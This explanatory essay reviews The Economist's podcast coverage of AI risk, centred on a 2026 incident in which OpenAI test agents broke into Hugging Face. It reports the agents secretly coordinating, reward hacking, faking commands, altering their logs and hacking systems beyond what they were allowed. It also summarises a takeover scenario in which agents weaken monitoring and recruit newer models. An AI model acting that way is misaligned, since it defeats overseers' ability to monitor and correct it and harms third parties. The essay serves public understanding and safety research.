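In March 2024 Jha presented *The science that built the AI revolution*, a four-part series from The Economist about how clunky artificial neurons developed into the large language models behind ChatGPT. The first episode compared human and artificial intelligence, with neuroscientists among its contributors. The third, with Li, explained how the web supplied huge datasets and how 3D arcade games led to the specialised chips that AI needed.

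Bengio contributed to the first episode. Its description introduced him as one of the "godfathers" of modern AI but did not mention his considerable fears about the technology. In the Obsolete interview, he said he used to think dangerous AI was so far away that little could be done about it. After seeing what GPT models could do, he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from 20–100 years to 5–20 years.

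Bengio divided the problem in two. Researchers must first find out how to build machines that do what people want, and he said they did not have "the inkling of a way" to do so convincingly. Governments must then get everyone to use the safe method, even if it is slower and more expensive. Bengio said some people want machines that are smarter than humans and independent of them, with an interest in their own survival. He thought working towards such machines should be a crime, like cloning humans.

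He preferred to speak of loss of control, because people could lose control of an AI and be harmed without being wiped out. This broader claim is easier to defend, and it gives governments a reason to act even if they think extinction is very unlikely.

### What counts as AGI

Jha returned to the subject in September 2024 with two episodes on artificial general intelligence. *AGI, part one* covered how philosophers and scientists define the term and whether it is useful for understanding progress. The outside contributors were Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, Susan Schneider of Florida Atlantic University and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a chief technology officer at Google, one of the companies pursuing AGI. The second episode discussed how to make AI better at reasoning and whether large language models were the right technology. Bengio, Gary Marcus and the psychologist Steven Pinker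 took part.

The definition of AGI matters to the argument about risk. OpenAI's charter defines it as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The Economist's article on the Davos interview used a looser definition, the ability to outperform humans on most intellectual tasks. Suppose a system could solve almost any scientific problem but acted only when asked a question. It would meet The Economist's definition but not OpenAI's. It might greatly help anyone designing a weapon, but it would be less likely than an autonomous system to escape its operators' control.

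A system could also fail both tests and still be very dangerous. An AI that was brilliant at breaking into computers but hopeless at most office jobs would not be AGI under either definition. Someone could therefore be right that AGI is decades away but wrong to feel safe. A system that does qualify as AGI is not necessarily dangerous. It is usually clearer to ask whether an AI can do a particular harmful thing and whether its operators could stop it.

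The second episode's guests disagreed sharply about current models. Marcus doubted that large language models would lead to general intelligence, while Bengio feared that human-level AI could be five years away. They were closer on policy, since Bengio wanted regulation and Marcus had testified to the United States Senate in favour of more, according to The Decoder's *AI elite calls for global prioritization of AI risks*.

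### Which guests signed the extinction statement

A 2024 version of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* names several hundred signatories, whom the centre had verified by email or personal contact. The table compares that list with the main outside guests of this period.

| Guest | Episode | On the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Mustafa Suleyman | September 2023 | Yes |
| Fei-Fei Li | November 2023 | No |
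| Daniel Dennett | December 2023 | Yes |
| Sam Altman | January 2024 | Yes |
| Satya Nadella | January 2024 | No |
| Yoshua Bengio | March and September 2024 | Yes |
| Melanie Mitchell | September 2024 | No |
| Susan Schneider | September 2024 | No |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | September 2024 | No |
| Steven Pinker | September 2024 | No |
| Gary Marcus | September 2024 | No |
| Geoffrey Hinton | March 2025 | Yes |

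Five of the 12 had signed the statement. A missing name is weak evidence of disagreement, since some people dislike group statements and others may never have seen this one. Nadella did not sign, but Microsoft's chief technology officer and chief scientific officer did. Even the signatories disagreed with one another. Dennett mocked the idea of an AI takeover, while Bengio feared something close to it.

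The programme often invited signatories to talk about other subjects. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister and another signatory, argued on the programme in 2024 that technology could strengthen democracy. The descriptions of the Li and Davos episodes mention existential risk by name, but the descriptions of the Suleyman and Hinton episodes and the two on AGI do not.

### Geoffrey Hinton on machines that understand

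Jha's interview with Hinton came out around March 12th 2025, five months after Hinton won the Nobel prize in physics. The episode's notes recommend an Economist podcast from March 8th as the latest in its series. The time stamp on the episode's image corresponds to Wednesday March 12th, and Babbage normally comes out on Wednesdays.

The Economist called the episode "AI is more human than you think". Hinton had wanted to understand the brain, and decades earlier he had begun trying to model it in software. An artificial neural network consists of simple units joined by connections of different strengths. During training, a method called backpropagation, which Hinton helped to develop, calculates how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the network's knowledge lies in the strengths of its connections rather than in rules someone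 has written down, much as a brain's knowledge is thought to lie in its synapses.

This is one reason Hinton compares AI to people. He told WNYC Studios in another interview that systems such as ChatGPT are much more like people than like computer programs, because engineers designed computers for people to program. He has argued elsewhere that a system cannot predict the next word of a conversation really well unless it understands what the speakers mean. Someone predicting the last line of a detective story, for example, will do much better after working out who committed the murder.

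Marcus had called the product of the same training method "autocomplete on steroids". He could point to the models' invented facts as a sign that they did not understand what they were writing, although people also misremember things confidently. The gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad four months after Hinton's interview is hard to explain by fluency alone. A sceptic can still refuse to call it understanding, since there is no agreed test for that. The argument about risk depends more on whether a system can form and carry out a plan than on whether people call what happens inside it understanding.

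Hinton's view strengthens the first step of that argument. The Economist reported that the speed of progress had surprised him and he thought neural networks could eventually think, reason and understand better than human brains. But a network that understands people perfectly might want to help them, want to harm them, or want nothing at all.

The Economist did not mention danger in the title, subtitle or description of the episode, which lasted just under 38 minutes. Jha may well have asked about it, since Hinton was by then almost as well known for his warnings as for his research. In an interview for the University of Edinburgh, where he had been a student, Hinton recalled wanting people to understand that there "really was an existential threat", though a longer-term one. Mounk's interview with him for another podcast in October 2025 was introduced as a discussion of how machines learn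 and the existential risks of AI.

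## The 2026 episodes on catastrophe, escaped AI agents and a slowdown

### Yann LeCun and what language models lack

In February 2026 Jha hosted an episode on world models. Its best-known guest was Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and had left Meta to found AMI Labs. The Economist introduced the episode by calling large language models' incomplete understanding of physical reality an "undeniable" blind spot, without attributing that judgement to anyone.

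In IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun argues that nobody will reach human-level intelligence by training on text alone. He says a person would need half a million years to read the text that trains a modern language model. A four-year-old has been awake for only about 16,000 hours but has taken in a comparable amount of data through sight, or through touch if blind. A world model would instead learn to predict what happens in physical surroundings, including the consequences of an action.

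The comparison shows that people do not get their common sense from reading, but not that a system trained on text will be weak at everything else. In September 2026, for example, an episode of The Economist's daily podcast discussed OpenAI's contentious announcement that it had solved one of the great problems in mathematics. Mathematicians do not need to know how a cup falls off a table, and neither do hackers or propagandists, so the lack of common sense does little to limit cyberattacks or disinformation. It matters more to the argument about extinction, because an AI that got rid of people would have to run power stations and chip factories without them. But LeCun and his rivals are trying to build systems that have this common sense.

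LeCun also doubts the current method more than the goal. In *AI for the Real World*, he told Gamble that today's models are useful but will "absolutely" not lead to human-level intelligence. He was selling an alternative, and Gamble's firm had invested in it. LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio, but French Tech Journal's *Yann LeCun on What Comes After LLMs* reports that he considers language models "intrinsically unsafe". This is presumably because a system that cannot predict the effects of its actions cannot check them beforehand.

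### Three grounds for expecting a catastrophe

A month later Jha presented The Economist's *AI catastrophe could be around the corner*. His guests were Alex Hern; Adam Beaumont, the director of Britain's AI Security Institute; and Jade Leung, its chief technology officer. The episode's description gave three grounds for alarm and linked each to a recent Economist article. The first was the dispute between Anthropic and America's government (a leader of March 5th on AI danger becoming real). The second was the help that AI could give malicious users (a briefing of the same date on an AI disaster getting closer). The third was evidence that models were becoming more capable of deceit (a February article on Britain as the world's nearest thing to an AI safety inspector). The episode and the leader shared a subject and an alarmed tone, but the episode's title referred to catastrophe rather than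 extinction, and its description ended by asking whether a catastrophe was imminent.

Anthropic signed a contract worth up to $200m with the Defense Department in July 2025. By late February, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic and the Pentagon Need Real Alignment on AI* (2026), the partnership had broken down and officials were threatening to call the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic had insisted that the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance. Sanders and Schneier recount in *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (2026) that OpenAI replaced Anthropic as a supplier within days. They trusted neither side and wanted to repair democratic institutions instead of relying on a more ethical company.

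This dispute bears on the danger from AI because it affects companies' incentives, though it doesn't show what AI models can do. In March, Fortune (2026) pointed out that governments had done so little that the world was relying on the industry to regulate itself through voluntary commitments and occasional tests of one another's models. When a company sets limits and promptly loses a customer to its main rival, other companies have a reason not to set any. But Anthropic's limit concerned what a government might do with a working model, so the case is only indirect evidence that the industry puts speed before safety.

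The evidence on misuse is more direct. The AI Security Institute, a research organisation within the British government, tests leading systems before release. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI released the model only after fixing them. A user who got past the safeguards would still need materials and laboratory skill to make a weapon, but the fixes show that inspection before release can do some good.

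But the institute depends on the companies for access. It was the only body outside America to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). By July it had found that models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain complicated cyber operations for long periods. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the models that attacked Hugging Face that month.

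Deceit is a different sort of problem because it undermines the tests themselves. Inspectors can learn little from a model that behaves well only when it suspects an inspection. However, the description referred only to the ability to deceive, not an inclination to do so. METR, a research organisation that studies AI agents, has since documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That many incidents rule out a single freak event, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many millions of other runs went as planned.

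### What happened at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. On July 16th the company announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had broken into part of its network over a weekend. The agents had accessed some internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no sign of tampering with the models it offers to the public, and it did not know whose AI was responsible.

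Five days later OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were its own. It had been testing how well its models could attack software, in an environment designed to keep them off the internet, and had deliberately made them less likely than usual to refuse to hack. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release was mainly responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on August 26th 2026, traces the trouble to May. Agents that were supposed to work alone had found a way to leave messages for one another during training. An OpenAI team noticed some of this late that month, but the people who dealt with a resulting breakdown in early July did not understand what was happening. They rebuilt the affected system, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests, but by July 8th the agents had a new message board.

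The agents' test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and that some turned to riskier methods the longer they worked. It also found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high score in a way its makers did not intend.

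METR and another research group, Redwood Research, studied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their findings. Around 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Within four hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task. But they had read a paper about the test and expected an automatic scorer to fail them for cheating. Most of those that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn how to fool this scorer, not looking for answers to the test as OpenAI had first reported. OpenAI's scorer did not check for cheating, so the agents gained nothing.

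Not all of them took part. One agent called the activity "clearly unethical" and declined. A second wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, and stopped, but went ahead after another agent posted "GO". LeCun's complaint about language models does not quite fit this case, since the second agent had recognised what was wrong with the plan.

OpenAI said that a system it already used elsewhere to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but nobody had applied it to these tests. When OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, it found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. METR and Redwood took no payment from OpenAI, but their agreement with the company did not cover the safeguards, and they did not check its report.

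### Two episodes about one attack

Hern presented the first Babbage episode on the affair, The Economist's *OpenAI’s alarming escape*, with his colleague Nikita Ostrovsky and Andrea Miotti, the head of ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on superintelligent AI. The Economist called the attack the "first ever fully autonomous AI hack", but Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, had said only that it was "possibly the first of its kind", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). "Fully autonomous" needs qualifying too, because OpenAI's staff had told the agents to hack software, though nobody had told them to hack Hugging Face.

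According to the episode's description, OpenAI's models had also targeted other companies. OpenAI had by then reported that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It had found nothing else on the scale of the Hugging Face break-in. The day before it admitted responsibility for that attack, OpenAI had also described pausing a different unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site.

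In the later episode, *Anatomy of an AI attack*, Jha, Hern and Ostrovsky discussed an investigation without an outside guest. The Economist wrote that the agents had "colluded against their makers", which is a fair description of what they did. They took control of some of OpenAI's own computers and tried to alter the records of their work. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. But the phrase goes too far if it is meant to describe their motive, because the agents were trying to fool a scoring program, and the investigators found that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans".

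The episode's list of topics included "self-exfiltration", which means a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. OpenAI's August account describes agents taking over servers but does not report any model copying itself out.

The attack is strong evidence that loss of control can happen. Hundreds of agents did dangerous things that nobody had ordered and their operators did not want. They behaved much as Hinton had predicted in 2023, when he argued that systems able to set their own subgoals would soon seek more control. Some put aside their assigned tasks to gain access and credentials that might be useful to the group.

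The evidence about extinction is much weaker. These agents were trying to pass a test, and OpenAI began stopping them on the day its alarm went off. Sceptics in the 2023 forecasting study said that an AI copying itself and avoiding shutdown would help change their minds, but there is no report that these agents did either. The agents also showed no sign of trying to harm people or of being able to survive without them.

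Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. In the takeover she describes, agents would first set up a hidden operation on an AI company's computers. They would then weaken the monitoring and recruit newer models, while the company handed them more and more of its work. By the time they controlled the company, governments and armies might depend on its systems. She expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months.

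A reader of Cotra's essay suggested, as a simpler explanation than "rogue agency", that the system was trying very hard to finish its task and that hiding information helped. This may well be true, but it is not very comforting, because the argument for existential risk has never required malice. The later steps of Cotra's story are more doubtful, because they require a company to miss the problem for a long time and newer models to side with older ones against their makers. The 50% figure is also not based on any defined scale. Her best point is that these agents made little effort to hide from people, and that a future group might try harder.

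### Why Jha went to look inside the models

That possibility is one reason to study interpretability, the subject of Jha's autumn episode *How to read the AI mind*. He travelled to Berkeley, California, for the episode, which featured Cameron Berg of Reciprocal Research and Robert Long and Derek Shiller of Eleos AI Research. The Economist linked the subject to the recent hacks, fears about biosecurity and "warnings of existential doom", and argued that scientists must understand how AI works internally to make it safer.

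A neural network is called a black box because engineers can see every number in it without knowing what the numbers mean. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which patterns of activity correspond to which ideas, and how one pattern leads to another. Suppose a pattern appears whenever a model writes something that it has the information to recognise as false. Researchers can suppress or strengthen the pattern and see whether the model becomes more or less truthful. A change would be better evidence that the pattern helps cause the false statements than they could get by reading the model's answers.

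An easier method is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. OpenAI and the outside investigators relied on it heavily after the Hugging Face attack and learned a great deal from it. In an interview with Persuasion, the interpretability researcher David Bau says this text is worth auditing but isn't "the full story". A model also does a lot of computation that never appears as words. If developers train models to produce reasoning that looks harmless, the models may learn to do so while still misbehaving.

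Interpretability could eventually catch this, but finding a pattern linked to deceit does not prove that the model has no other way to deceive. So an inspection that finds nothing is reassuring only if the inspectors know how much they could have missed.

The episode also covered "digital minds", and the same tools may help with the question of whether AI systems have experiences. A model trained on human writing will describe feelings whether or not it has any, so its answers are weak evidence either way. Jha had discussed AI consciousness in August on The Intelligence, in The Economist's *I, robot?*, one of his few appearances as an interviewee. The published text includes the questions but not his answers.

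That autumn, Jha also interviewed the physicist Carlo Rovelli on Babbage about subjects including nuclear weapons and human survival. An episode in early October covered the Nobel prizes.

### Whether a pause is possible

By September some of the people building AI were asking to slow down. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) reported in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk all backed the idea. Altman had told The Economist in 2024 that halting progress would be a mistake. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that the world was "considerably closer to real danger in 2026" than it had been in 2023.

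On September 16th Hern discussed on The Intelligence whether a pause was possible. The Economist listed "human extinction" among the topics and linked to an article from the day before on the idea that making AI safer might be possible but agreeing to do so might not be.

Samrat X and Sharma suspect that the executives' motives are self-serving but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A pause could suit a company that is ahead, so it is worth looking closely at who would have to stop and for how long.

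Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objects to the premise. In The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn’t Power* (2026), he argues, as he has with Sayash Kapoor, for treating AI as a "normal technology", similar enough to earlier revolutionary ones that people already know roughly how to deal with it. If that is right, a general pause would delay the benefits for little gain. The Hugging Face attack partly supports his view, because monitoring that OpenAI already had would probably have caught it. But OpenAI, one of the world's leading AI companies, had failed to use that monitoring, which counts against his view.

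However, people can reject the idea of superintelligence and still object to the present pace of AI development. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport dismisses recursive self-improvement as an old trope. He still thinks the race to build superintelligence is harmful, because people who believe humanity's fate depends on winning it will care less about the damage they do along the way.

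A pause might also hurt defenders. Fortune (2026) reported in July that when Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, the safety guardrails blocked much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Delangue concluded that every defender needs broad access to AI. A pause would not take away the open models that attackers can already download, but it would deny them the stronger models that come next. This objection is therefore more relevant to who should get access to models than to whether to build stronger ones.

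OpenAI has shown that a single company can stop training for a time. After the attack, it paused part of the training of its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. But OpenAI could decide for itself when to resume, and it expected many other companies' models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon.

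A longer pause would therefore need an agreement between rivals and a way to catch anyone who broke it. *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification* compares this with nuclear treaties and Ronald Reagan's rule of "trust, but verify". Its author runs a company that works on verification technology and acknowledges that interest. Inspectors might be able to monitor the largest training runs, which need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It would be much harder to check that nobody was working on better methods, which might make a smaller and less visible run enough. Companies in countries that refused inspection could also carry on, and a pause would give them the lead.
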